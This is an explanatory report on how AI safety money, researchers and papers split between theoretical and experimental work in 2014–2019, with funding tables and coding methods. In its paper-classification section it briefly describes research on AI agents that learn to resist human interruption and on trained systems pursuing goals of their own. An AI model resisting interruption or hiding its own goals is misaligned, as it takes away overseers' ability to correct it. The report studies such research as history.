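# How AI safety money and research were divided between theory and experiment, 2014–2019

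## What the AI safety field was in 2014–2019 and what the neglect claim says

AI safety is the field of research that aims to reduce risks from artificial intelligence. In 2014–2019, many people who described their work as AI safety were concerned with a specific danger, that a future AI system much more capable than humans would pursue a goal nobody meant it to have. Nobody could study such a system directly, because none existed. Some researchers therefore did mathematics and philosophy. They wrote down a formal model of a perfectly rational agent and asked what it would believe and how it would choose. Others ran experiments on how the machine learning systems of the day, programs that learn their behaviour from data or trial and error, went wrong.

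The formal approach came first. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) dates it to the 2000s, when writers on AI risk moved from futurist speculation to decision theory (the mathematics of rational choice) and Bayesianism (the view that beliefs are probabilities, which evidence revises). AI research in general was also moving towards treating an AI system as an agent that maximises expected value, so it was not odd at the time for a safety researcher to start with the ideal agent. The rest of AI changed in the 2010s, when deep learning, which trains large neural networks on a lot of data, began to beat other methods at one task after another. A trained network does not closely resemble the ideal agent of decision theory.

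A common complaint is therefore that early AI safety funders and researchers focused on the theory of idealized agents and neglected experiments on machine learning. Much of this can be checked. Funders announced their grants, charities reported their budgets and researchers published papers, so we can at least try to count how much went to theory and how much to experiment.

### The organisations

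In 2014 two institutes made up nearly the whole field. One was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its best-known research programme is agent foundations, the mathematics of idealized reasoners. The programme covers decision theory, logical uncertainty (how confident to be in a mathematical statement one has not yet proved) and self-reference (how a reasoner can reason about itself). The other institute, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), opened at Oxford in 2005 under the philosopher Nick Bostrom and closed in 2024. It worked mostly on very broad questions about humanity's long-run prospects, which its members called macrostrategy.

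Both organizations were small. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an overview by a charity evaluator that was then looking for new causes to fund, put the annual budget of each at about $1 million. It also said that MIRI's research involved more mathematics, formal logic and formal philosophy than much work in machine learning. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), the main early attempt to add up the field's spending, said that MIRI's 2014 agenda "placed little emphasis on deep learning".

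The new money came from two other organizations. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that started in 2014, received $10 million from Elon Musk to pass on to researchers. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell, made AI safety a focus area in 2016 and soon became the field's dominant funder. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of 323 events in the field's history. It made all its grants in the 2010s under the old name.

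In the universities, the most important newcomer was the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, under Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook. In industry, DeepMind (a London company that Google owned), OpenAI (which Musk and Sam Altman helped to start) and Google Brain (Google's own deep learning group) had people working on safety. AI Impacts guessed that at the end of 2016 there were three to four full-time safety researchers at DeepMind and between a half and one and a half at OpenAI and Google Brain. Even at the top of those ranges, the three company teams together were no larger than MIRI, which had seven research fellows.

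### The six years in outline

Most of these dates come from *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology of the field.

- 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*. The book argues that AI could pass from human level to far beyond it very quickly, and that the result could be an extremely powerful agent whose objectives conflict with human interests.
- 2015: FLI holds a conference in Puerto Rico, publishes an open letter that calls for research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and awards its first grants. Its call for proposals ranges well beyond agent theory, to software verification, security, law and economics. OpenAI starts in December.
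- 2016: Dario Amodei and co-authors publish "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which recasts safety as a list of problems that researchers can study in machine learning systems. CHAI launches.
- 2017: The laboratory teams grow. Most of DeepMind's safety hires had arrived right at the end of 2016, so this is their first full year. Open Philanthropy gives $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI.
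- 2018: Near the end of the year MIRI announces a policy of nondisclosure by default, under which its new research stays private unless there is a reason to publish it.
- 2019: Open Philanthropy commits $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

The largest sums on this list are also the hardest to classify as theory or experiment. The OpenAI grant was general support, which the recipient may use for any of its work, so its terms do not show how much paid for safety experiments. CSET studies policy, so its $55 million fits neither category. "Concrete Problems" is also hard to classify, because people usually credit it with starting the turn to experiments, but it does not report any.

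### Who makes the claim and who disputes it

One of the harshest versions of the neglect claim is a reader's reply to *The Field of AI Alignment*, a post-mortem by the researcher John Wentworth. (Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with getting a system to pursue the goals people intend.) Wentworth thought researchers avoid the hard problems, and he compared the field to the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because he can see there. The reader took the opposite view, calling agent foundations "a castle in the clouds" and the long wait before experiments on real models "the biggest epistemic failure in the history of the AI alignment community".

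The reader argues that agent foundations research sometimes makes assumptions that don't hold for real neural networks, such as that an agent has infinite computing power or that a strict boundary separates its reasoning from the outside world. Real networks have finite computing power, and researchers can probe and alter what goes on inside them. On this account, the mismatch started to become apparent in the mid-2010s, but many researchers stayed with theory for a long time afterwards. If so, theory's share of the field should still have been high some years after 2015.

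Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, makes a related complaint, but about mistaken ideas more than a mistaken method. He argues that misunderstandings of reinforcement learning (training by reward) in founding texts, including *Superintelligence*, wasted "tens of thousands of researcher-hours". He includes thousands of his own, spent proving theorems about power-seeking. His figure is a rough guess with no dates attached. At 2,000 working hours a year, 20,000 hours is ten years of one person's work, which is little for an established science but a lot for a field whose largest technical group had seven fellows. He also suspects that some experimental work rests on the same mistaken ideas, so a count of theory against experiment would capture only part of his complaint.

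Richard Ngo, who worked on safety at OpenAI, accepts that the field turned towards experiment and thinks this did harm, because so much of the resulting work sped up AI development. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026) he describes a partial shift to a "more pragmatic and empirical approach" around the time OpenAI started and Open Philanthropy became active, which was 2015 or 2016. If Ngo has the date right, most of 2014–2019 came after the shift began, and the complaint about a long delay looks weaker.

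One commenter on the first post in Ngo's series, *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*, insists that nobody has seriously tried to build a physics-like theory of intelligence. The commenter says that only "a few people (various academics, MIRI)" have come close, compared with all the effort that has gone into improving deep learning. This may well be true, but it compares theory with the whole deep learning industry. The critics are comparing theory with experiments done for the sake of safety, which are a far smaller quantity. Theory could be tiny compared with the industry and still be large compared with those experiments.

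Experiments look plentiful if AI safety includes all academic research on current systems that might help make advanced AI safe. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts work by academics who may never have thought about advanced AI, on the premise that at least some of it will carry over. Its clearest example is transparency, the attempt to see what a trained system has learned, which it calls a core mechanism in 6 of 11 current alignment proposals. AI Impacts excluded this work by counting only organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce the risk from superintelligent machines.

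MIRI's research agenda was also mixed. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a 2016 talk by Taylor, described a new MIRI project on future systems that share many qualities with the machine learning of the time. However much work followed, MIRI's whole budget can't simply be counted as spending on agent foundations.

The worry about balance also predates the current argument, and at least one observer noticed the imbalance while it still existed. In February 2017, AI Impacts described MIRI's agenda as still the largest coherent research project in the field and urged the community to develop more senior researchers who could take forward "Concrete Problems" and other agendas.

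Someone who says the field neglected experiments and someone who denies it can therefore both cite correct figures, if one uses 2014 and the other 2019, or if one defines the field narrowly and the other broadly. Even if the share going to experiments was low, a critic who says it was too low has to say how much would have been enough.

### Money, people and papers

Effort can be measured in three ways: money spent, people employed and papers published. These measures can lead to different conclusions about the same year.

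Salaries are the clearest reason why theory's share of the money can differ from its share of the researchers. AI Impacts notes that when a researcher leaves a lightly funded post at a non-profit for OpenAI, the cost of employing them rises roughly tenfold by its figures, though the work may be much the same. It assumed that a researcher at a company costs $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing, which implies something like $30,000 before the move. In a hypothetical field with two theorists at $30,000 each and one experimenter at $300,000, theory would have two thirds of the people but one sixth of the money. The problem was real in 2016, when several key researchers left non-profits and universities for DeepMind and OpenAI.

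The tenfold gap is probably an extreme case. MIRI's 2016 budget of $1.75 million works out to $250,000 for each of its seven research fellows, not far below the company figure, though that budget also paid for everything else MIRI did. The size of the distortion depends on whether one counts a non-profit's overheads as part of the cost of its researchers, as AI Impacts did for the companies. The direction seems clearer, because where experiments happen mostly at well-paying laboratories, spending will make the experimental side look bigger than a headcount does.

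Annual funding totals also depend on whether grants are counted when they are awarded or when they are spent. FLI awarded its grants in 2015, but universities are slow to release funds, and AI Impacts assumed that the recipients spent nothing that year, 37% of the money in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. A single grant can also dominate a year's total. One $30 million grant to OpenAI accounts for most of the jump in Open Philanthropy's technical safety funding in 2017.

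Headcounts are a closer measure of effort, but the data are worse. Companies did not publish the size of their safety teams. The DeepMind figure above is based on anecdotal information about hiring, and many people spent only part of their time on safety, so they have to be counted as fractions.

Counting papers has the advantage that anyone can open one and see whether a proof or an experiment carries the main result, but a short workshop note counts the same as two years' work by ten people. Secrecy is a more serious problem, because after MIRI changed its policy in 2018, a paper count would show less output from MIRI even if its staff were working just as hard, and outsiders cannot tell from publications what kind of work they were doing.

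*A genealogy of AI safety* finds that interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, received about 37 times more scientific attention than its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. This ratio is unreliable for the 2010s because the dataset runs from 2005 to mid-2026, it measures attention by a proxy count of papers, and grants leave out whatever companies spent on their own staff. Still, someone who knew only the grants would have badly misjudged how much research there was.

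### The order of the steps

Checking the claim starts with defining AI safety, theoretical work and empirical work, because every later figure depends on those definitions. The next step is to estimate total spending and its split, and then to go through the individual grants of the two funders that published them, FLI in 2015 and Open Philanthropy from 2016 to 2019. Strategy and forecasting grants, such as the one to CSET, then have to be removed from the totals, or they will lower the shares of both theory and experiment. MIRI's work before and after its 2018 policy needs to be treated separately, because MIRI did so much of the theoretical work.

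The report next covers the number of full-time technical researchers. It then turns to papers, with a field-wide tally drawn from annual reviews, newsletters and bibliographies, a more detailed classification of CHAI's output, and a comparison of where the work appeared and who cited it. The question of neglect comes after all these counts because answering it means comparing them with a standard that they can't provide.

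## Deciding what counts as AI safety and what counts as theoretical or empirical

What counts as AI safety and what counts as theoretical work are both matters of choice, and either choice can change whether the field looks mostly theoretical or mostly experimental.

### Drawing the boundary by aim or by topic

The narrow boundary includes work by people or organisations who said at the time that they aimed to reduce risks from advanced AI. The broad boundary includes any work on a safety-relevant topic, whatever its authors' aims. A paper on why image classifiers fail in fog falls within the broad boundary but probably not the narrow one.

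To apply the narrow boundary, the person sorting the papers looks for a statement of aim from the period, whether in the paper's introduction, in its acknowledgements or on the website of the group that produced it. For an organisation with a single purpose, such as MIRI, the organisation's mission is enough. Otherwise *Logical Induction*, probably MIRI's best-known paper of these years, might be excluded, because its abstract never mentions danger from AI. For a company, the paper or the team has to state the aim. If the company's mission were enough, even OpenAI's work on teaching computers to play video games would count as safety research, because OpenAI said that it wanted advanced AI to benefit everyone. A stated aim is also easy to add, and applicants for money have a reason to add one, which is a difficulty with FLI's 2015 grants.

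Broad counts are much larger. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project that publishes data on research, has released three editions of one such count. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, or 2% of all AI research. The next edition, *Still a drop in the bucket*, counted about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023. The latest covers 2019 to 2024, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. For that edition, ETO's *AI safety* page credits 11,829 articles, or 21% of the world's output, to American authors, so the total should be between 55,000 and 58,000.

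The oldest edition is the most useful for a study of 2014–2019, since the latest overlaps with the period only in 2019. But most of its 30,000 articles date from after 2019. ETO reports that output rose 315% between 2017 and 2022. If it grew at a constant rate, there were about 2,200 articles in 2017, 2,900 in 2018 and 3,900 in 2019. The same calculation on the second edition gives about 4,400 for 2019. So the broadly defined field was probably producing around 4,000 articles a year by the end of the period, when the narrowly defined field employed a few dozen people.

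ETO's totals come from a classifier that makes large errors. According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand to build and test it. On the test articles, 73.1% of those it flagged were about safety, and it found 79.8% of those that were. These errors nearly cancel in the total, because 30,000 × 0.731 / 0.798 is about 27,500, but they still distort the composition, because more than a quarter of the flagged articles aren't about safety. The true share of false alarms may well be higher, because some of the test articles came from safety-relevant conferences and workshops. Safety papers are much rarer in AI research as a whole, and the rarer they are, the larger the share of flagged articles that are false alarms.

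The definition behind the classifier also affects the balance between theory and experiment. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* counts research on whether deployed AI systems do their intended job without harmful side effects. This includes work on robustness (whether a system keeps working when its inputs change), explainability and bias. The definition excludes research agendas, and papers that mainly reframe a problem or define questions for later work are less likely to count. These rules would probably exclude "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". ETO also marks down papers that rely on benchmark scores to make their case, which removes some experimental work. My guess is that the rules remove more conceptual work, because they include whole topics made up mainly of experiments by default.

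CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* is similar in this respect. It defines the field by unintended behaviour in AI systems, and it puts its cluster of papers on AI risks and futures, the subject closest to MIRI's and FHI's concerns, in an appendix.

A stricter definition of the topic gives a much lower share. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to sort every paper accepted from 2019 onwards by three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), with separate classes for work on reliability, explainability and fairness. In 2019 only 9 of 2,701 accepted papers, or 0.3%, were about AI safety. At ETO's 2%, there would have been about 54. Five of the nine had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, so the narrow boundary might keep only those five. These conferences are a poor place to look for the narrow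 field, though, because much of its work appeared in workshops, preprints and blog posts.

#### Adversarial examples

Research on adversarial examples accounts for a lot of the gap. These are inputs that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a trained model gets them wrong. For example, a classifier might label an altered picture of a panda as a gibbon. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini kept a list of all the papers on the subject that he could find, and he gave its length as "1000+" in a reading guide last updated in November 2019 (Carlini 2018). That figure is a minimum, and he may have written it some time before the last update.

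The list grew until September 2025, when it had 13,697 entries according to Waseda University's *New pages*. Waseda's automatic continuation of the list had found another 2,806 papers by September 2026. The great majority of this literature therefore came after 2019, so the list's current length greatly overstates how much was published in the 2010s.

Even 1,000 papers on adversarial examples would far outnumber those in the narrow field. Suppose the narrow field has 100 papers, half theoretical and half empirical, and the 1,000 added papers are all empirical. Theory's share falls from 50% to under 5%, though no safety researcher has done anything differently.

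Some coders would count only papers about defending a model, arguing that a new attack makes nothing safer. This also changes the figures a lot. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) searched 612,495 papers from ten years of arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review. It found just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples and 1,652 that might concern defences, about one in six. The proportion looks higher at the top conferences. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) found more than 400 papers on attacks and defences at six leading venues in three years. About 74% of those at the machine learning venues dealt with defences, against 40% at the computer vision venues. I would count attacks as well, since a defence is hard to test without them, but a tally should give totals both with and without them.

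#### What a keyword search finds

Another way to draw a broad boundary is to search databases of academic papers for safety terms. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) did this in *AI safety* for papers from 1985 to 2019, adjusting each search until about 90% of a sample of the results was relevant. They found that activity had increased significantly since 2015, and that interpretability contributed most to the growth.

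The 90% figure measures how few irrelevant papers got in, but it doesn't show how many relevant ones the searches missed. There is reason to think they missed theory papers in particular. Juric and colleagues had no search for decision theory or logical uncertainty, and their search for value alignment required the word "ethics". They gave up on verifiability, a topic where one would expect proofs, because they couldn't get clean results. They also warn that a lot of interesting work never reached peer-reviewed outlets and that MIRI had decided not to publish most of its research.

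Meanwhile the searches picked up a good deal that few people at MIRI or DeepMind would have recognised as their field. The journal with the most technical papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*, with 249, and "fuzzy systems" appeared as a keyword 929 times. (Fuzzy systems reason with degrees of truth, and engineers have used them for decades.)

The critics object to how a particular community used its money and time, so the narrow boundary is the right one for testing their complaint. Broad counts matter later, in judging whether safety researchers had reason to leave experiments to others. Anyone who reports what share of the work was theoretical should say which boundary they used.

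### A rule for telling theory from experiment

A workable rule is to classify a paper by the kind of evidence that supports its main claim. The coder first writes the claim in one sentence, based on the abstract and introduction, and then considers whether it would still be supported if the experiments were removed, or if the proofs and arguments were. The paper is empirical if the claim depends only on the experiments, theoretical if it depends only on the proofs or arguments, and mixed if it depends on both.

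Research on certified defences against adversarial examples is a clear example of work that is both theoretical and empirical. Papers on these defences prove that no small change to an input can alter the model's answer, then run the model to show that it is still accurate enough to be useful. The proof and the accuracy results are not very useful without each other.

Seven well-known safety papers show how the rule works:

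- **"Concrete Problems in AI Safety"** (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) is theoretical, since its case rests on argument alone. A coder who goes by influence would call it empirical, and one who follows ETO would leave it out as an agenda.
- **"Safely Interruptible Agents"** (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) is theoretical. It contains proofs that some learning algorithms won't learn to resist or seek interruption by a human operator. Because one of them is Q-learning, a standard method that people actually use, a coder who goes by subject might hesitate.
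- **"Logical Induction"** (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) is theoretical, and I can't see honest coders differing. Its main result is an algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, with a proof that no efficient betting strategy can exploit those probabilities without limit.
- **"AI Safety Gridworlds"** (Leike and colleagues, 2017) is empirical. It presents eight kinds of small test environment and shows that two learning algorithms of the day do badly in them. The environments would still exist without the test runs, so a coder who thinks that their design is the main contribution could choose mixed.
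- **"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences"** (Christiano and colleagues, 2017) is clearly empirical. The researchers trained systems to play Atari games and move simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips looked better. Any argument will be about the boundary, because the method is also useful to people with no interest in safety.
- **"AI Safety via Debate"** (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) is the hardest of the seven. It proposes that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and uses complexity theory, the mathematics of how hard problems are, to argue that this could settle questions too hard for the judge alone. It also reports an experiment in which debate raised a weak image classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. I would call it theoretical, since the proposal stands without the experiment, but mixed is a reasonable answer.
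- **"Risks from Learned Optimization"** (Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) is theoretical. It argues that training could produce a system that pursues a goal of its own, different from the one its designers trained it on. It has no experiments. Juric and colleagues called the idea important but said that its relevance to current practice was "yet to be demonstrated".

Most of these disagreements arise because one coder classifies a paper by its evidence and another by its subject or influence. Written instructions can prevent many of them, for example by stating that a theorem about a real algorithm still counts as theoretical. They can't settle the disagreement over the debate paper, because the two coders disagree about what it mainly claims.

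### Reporting how far coders agree

At least two people should therefore code the same papers without seeing each other's answers. The simplest measure to report is the percentage of papers on which they agree, but this can overstate how reliable their coding is. If 90% of the papers are obviously empirical, two coders who label every paper "empirical" will agree on all of them without judging any.

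Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of papers on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the proportion on which they would be expected to agree by chance, given how often each coder used each class. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose that coders A and B sort 50 papers as follows (the numbers are invented):

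| | B: theoretical | B: empirical | B: mixed | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: theoretical | 18 | 1 | 3 | 22 |
| A: empirical | 0 | 17 | 2 | 19 |
| A: mixed | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| B's total | 20 | 21 | 9 | 50 |

They agree on 18 + 17 + 4 = 39 papers, so pₒ is 39/50 = 0.78. To get pₑ, multiply the two coders' totals for each class, add the results and divide by 50²:

pₑ = (22 × 20 + 19 × 21 + 9 × 9) / 2,500 = 0.368

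Kappa is then (0.78 − 0.368) / (1 − 0.368), or about 0.65. By a common rule of thumb, anything from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement, though the cut-offs are arbitrary.

Ten of the eleven disagreements involve the mixed class, and of the 14 papers that at least one coder called mixed, the coders agree on only four. Kappa rises to about 0.75 if a disagreement between mixed and either other class counts half as much as one between theoretical and empirical. The coders can tell theory from experiment quite well, but they don't agree on what mixed means.

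It is better to report mixed papers separately, because their classification can change theory's share more than the choice of coder does. Coder A calls 44% of the papers theoretical and coder B 40%, but A's figure would rise to 62% if all the mixed papers were counted as theory. Without a mixed class, coders have to assign each mixed paper to one side, and nobody can undo those choices later because they aren't recorded. Theory's share is best given as a range, here 40% to 62%, which covers both coders and both extreme ways of assigning the mixed papers.

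Published counts rarely give enough information to judge them this way. Two trained researchers with a detailed written definition independently labelled 256 of ETO's articles as relevant to AI safety or not, and ETO reports that they agreed on 75%. If each marked half the articles as relevant, kappa is 0.50. If each marked only a fifth, it is about 0.22, which is poor. With this much disagreement, a difference of a few percentage points between two broad counts probably means nothing.

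The coders should report the kappa calculated before they discuss their answers, because discussion tends to push it towards 1. They should also publish the list of papers with both sets of codes, so that a reader who disagrees with how debate was coded can change that entry and see how much the total changes.

### Sorting by the kind of system instead

Theory versus experiment may not be the best way to divide the field. *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues, 2020) sorts safety work by the kind of AI it concerns. It distinguishes artefacts (what a system is, such as an agent or a classifier) from techniques (how people build it, such as with neural networks). The paper uses research and media documents from AITopics, an archive run by the main American AI association, to examine which safety issues come up with which artefacts and techniques.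 It finds that safety research is heavily weighted towards certain paradigms and does too little to anticipate future ones.

Sorting by paradigm gets closer to the part of the critics' complaint that is about theory of idealized agents. A proof about Q-learning and a proof about a reasoner with unlimited computing power are both theoretical, but only the first is about the machine learning of the day. But sorting by paradigm cannot replace the rule about evidence, because it would put a proof about Q-learning and an experiment with Q-learning in the same category. The number of documents that mention a technique is also a weak measure of how much research was done on it.

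The two can be combined. Each paper gets one code for its evidence and another for the kind of system it is about:

| Work | Evidence for the main claim | Kind of system |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete Problems in AI Safety | Argument | Machine learning |
| Safely Interruptible Agents | Proof | Both |
| Logical Induction | Proof | Idealized reasoner |
| AI Safety Gridworlds | Experiment | Machine learning |
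| Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences | Experiment | Machine learning |
| AI Safety via Debate | Argument and proof, with a small experiment | Both |
| Risks from Learned Optimization | Argument | Machine learning |

Five of the seven papers are theoretical, if debate counts as theory, but only "Logical Induction" is purely about an idealized reasoner. At least two of the other four, "Concrete Problems" and "Risks from Learned Optimization", are not evidence of a fixation on ideal agents. These proportions are not an estimate for the whole field, since the papers are famous and several were included because they are hard to classify.

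Many records lack the detail needed to classify work as theoretical or empirical. A coder can usually tell whether a paper counts as AI safety and whether it is theoretical or empirical, as with the papers from CHAI or those in the later tally of the narrow field. Grants are harder to classify because the public description may be only a sentence long. A general support grant is left unclassified unless other evidence shows how the recipient used the money.

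## Estimating total spending and its split, 2014–2019

Most figures for AI safety spending before 2018 go back to a single spreadsheet, which Seb Farquhar compiled in early 2017 for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity in Oxford. AI Impacts republished his write-up as a guest post. Farquhar didn't split the spending between theory and experiment, but he published the data line by line, so anyone can check his sums and work out a split. Nobody seems to have published anything as detailed for 2018 or 2019, and only rough totals exist for those years.

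### How Farquhar built the estimate

Farquhar began by listing projects that described themselves as focused on AI safety, or that people in the field told him were. This criterion is close to the narrow boundary. If an organisation spent only part of its time on AI safety, he looked at its projects and counted a proportion of its budget.

He then gave each project a figure for each year. He tried to count money in the year when the work happened, not the year of the award. How he got the figure depended on the kind of organisation:

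- **Non-profits and institutes.** For MIRI he used the budget it had published for its 2016 fundraiser. For FHI he relied on a conversation.
- **Companies.** He talked to some of the researchers, and to people outside the companies, about how much of each researcher's time went on safety. He then multiplied by $300,000 a year. OpenAI's entry for 2016, for example, assumes one full-time researcher and half of another, and 1.5 × $300,000 is $450,000. Google Brain's entry is half a researcher, or $150,000.
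- **FLI grants.** He put 37% of every grant in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. A grant of $250,000 would therefore appear as $92,500 in 2016 and $77,500 in 2017, with the last $80,000 falling outside the table. He based the schedule on aggregate data and warned that it would be wrong for individual grants.

The 2017 column is a forecast that Farquhar called "a very loose guess". He had not asked the new research centres how fast they expected to grow.

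The CEA version of the post has the full table, here in millions of dollars:

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 0.95 | 2.35 | 4.66 | 5.66 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Outreach | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 1.10 |
| Rationality training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | not known |
| **Total** | **1.75** | **3.28** | **6.56** | **9.09** |

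So spending roughly doubled in 2015 and doubled again in 2016, from a very low base.

### Checking the totals

The totals for 2014, 2015 and 2016 match the spreadsheet to within rounding. The 2017 forecast has more problems.

First, the ethics and outreach rows in the published table appear to be swapped. In the spreadsheet, ethics projects total about $0.17 million in 2016 and $1.10 million in 2017. Nearly all of the 2017 money is for two university centres, one at Cambridge and one at Carnegie Mellon, at $0.5 million each. Outreach projects total about $0.18 million in 2016 and $0.16 million in 2017. The published table has the same figures, apart from rounding, under the opposite labels. Farquhar's text supports the spreadsheet. He wrote that there was little focused outreach work and that explicit outreach projects remained small, which would be odd if he expected outreach to grow sixfold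 in a year. The swap doesn't affect the total or the technical figures, but it makes the table's 2017 outreach figure about seven times too high.

The second problem is that there are two totals for 2017, $9.09 million in the table and $10.5 million in the pie chart. Farquhar explained $1 million of the difference. He had no 2017 figure for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that teaches reasoning skills, so he left it out of the table and assumed $1 million for it in the chart. The other $0.41 million is unexplained. He revised the post after a colleague's comments, so the chart and the table may come from different versions of the data, but this is speculation.

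The $9.09 million figure is safer to use because counting CFAR only in 2017 exaggerates the growth. Farquhar noted that CFAR spent $920,000 in 2015, but the table lists nothing for it that year and $40,000 for 2016. If CFAR belongs in the field, the 2015 total should be about $4.2 million instead of $3.28 million.

Farquhar also made smaller errors. He wrote that more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes in 2016, but the spreadsheet's 45 lines cover just over 30 organisations, because several universities appear more than once. He also wrote that strategy budgets grew by about 20% in 2016, but in his table they grew by 61%.

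An outside check is possible only for the start of the period. GiveWell's August 2015 figure of about $1 million each for MIRI and FHI is close to Farquhar's 2014 figures of $0.95 million for MIRI and $0.80 million for FHI. It is far below his $1.65 million for MIRI in 2015, but GiveWell may well have used the previous year's budget. Judging by GiveWell's figure, Farquhar appears to have counted about four fifths of FHI's budget as AI safety, which seems high for an institute that worked on humanity's prospects in general. If that share is too high, it would inflate the 2014 total but not the technical part of it.

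### Splitting the technical money

Farquhar gave each line of the spreadsheet a short subfield tag. MIRI has two technical lines, one for its own budget, tagged "Logic", and one for a small FLI grant, tagged "Technical". The lines for DeepMind, OpenAI, Google Brain and CHAI are tagged "Technical Deep RL" (deep reinforcement learning). The other 20 technical lines are FLI grants to other recipients. Their tags, such as "Value loading", "Verification" or "Technical", don't show whether the work was theoretical or empirical.

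A simple way to get a first split is to count MIRI as theory and the four deep RL lines as empirical, and to leave the other 20 FLI grants as an unclassified remainder. For 2016, this means:

- Theory: $1.75 million for MIRI's own budget and $0.09 million for its FLI grant, or $1.84 million.
- Empirical: $1.00 million for DeepMind, $0.45 million for OpenAI, $0.15 million for Google Brain and $0.05 million for CHAI, or $1.65 million.
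- Unclassified: the other $1.17 million.

Dividing each by the $4.66 million total gives 39%, 35% and 25%. The other years work the same way (percentages may not add to 100 because of rounding):

| | Technical spending | Theory | Empirical | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.95m | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2015 | $2.35m | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| 2016 | $4.66m | 39% | 35% | 25% |
| 2017 (forecast) | $5.66m | 37% | 46% | 17% |

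The 2014 figure is 100% only because MIRI was the one organisation with a technical line that year. FHI also did a little technical work, but all its money is counted under strategy.

Theory's share of spending fell quickly because the company teams and the FLI grants grew from almost nothing. Spending on theory also grew over these years, and MIRI's budget nearly doubled between 2014 and 2016. These figures therefore give little support to the claim that money for theory crowded out money for experiments.

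Whether theoretical or empirical work received more money in 2016 depends on the unclassified grants. Theory's share would be 65% if all of them were theoretical and 39% if all of them were empirical. Theory received more if above about 42% of the unclassified money went to theoretical work. For 2017 the range is narrower, from 37% to 54%, and theory leads only if more than about three quarters of the unclassified money was theoretical.

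### Assumptions that change the split

The range from the unclassified grants takes the other entries as correct, and several of them are doubtful.

The 2015 column includes $150,000 for OpenAI, the cost of half a researcher for a year. But OpenAI only started in December 2015, so this can't be right if spending is meant to be counted when the work happened. Removing the $150,000 raises theory's share of technical spending in 2015 from 70% to 75%.

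DeepMind's entry for 2016 has a similar but bigger problem. The spreadsheet lists $1.00 million. According to a note, that figure is loosely based on one existing researcher and three new hires. Farquhar also wrote that most of the new hires arrived at the very end of the year. If so, they did almost no work in 2016, and DeepMind's spending that year was probably closer to the $0.40 million he listed for 2015.

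It's also doubtful whether all the deep RL money was empirical. DeepMind's existing safety researcher appears in the note as "LO", initials that fit Laurent Orseau, who worked there. He is the first author of "Safely Interruptible Agents", which is theoretical by the rule about evidence. If DeepMind's early safety work was mostly theoretical, so was most of the money counted as empirical in 2015, and theory's share that year was about 93%. CHAI's line has a similar weakness, because its subject was inverse reinforcement learning (working out what someone wants from what they do), which people study with proofs as well as experiments.

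The estimate also depends on the figure of $300,000 per company researcher, because nearly all the empirical spending is a headcount multiplied by that figure. Farquhar's 2016 entries for the three companies imply about 5.3 researchers. At $336,000 each, empirical spending would equal MIRI's.

Here is how 2016 looks when one changes these assumptions:

| Assumption about 2016 | Theory | Empirical | Unclassified |
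|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar's figures as they stand | 39% | 35% | 25% |
| Company researchers cost $150,000 | 48% | 22% | 30% |
| Company researchers cost $450,000 | 34% | 45% | 21% |
| DeepMind spent $0.40m, not $1.00m | 45% | 26% | 29% |
| DeepMind spent $0.40m, all on theory | 55% | 16% | 29% |

Both corrections to DeepMind favour theory, and they seem more likely than not to be right. A third correction favours experiment, because MIRI's whole budget counts as theory here even though MIRI began a project in 2016 on systems like the machine learning of the day. That probably matters less than it seems, since research about machine learning can still consist of arguments and proofs.

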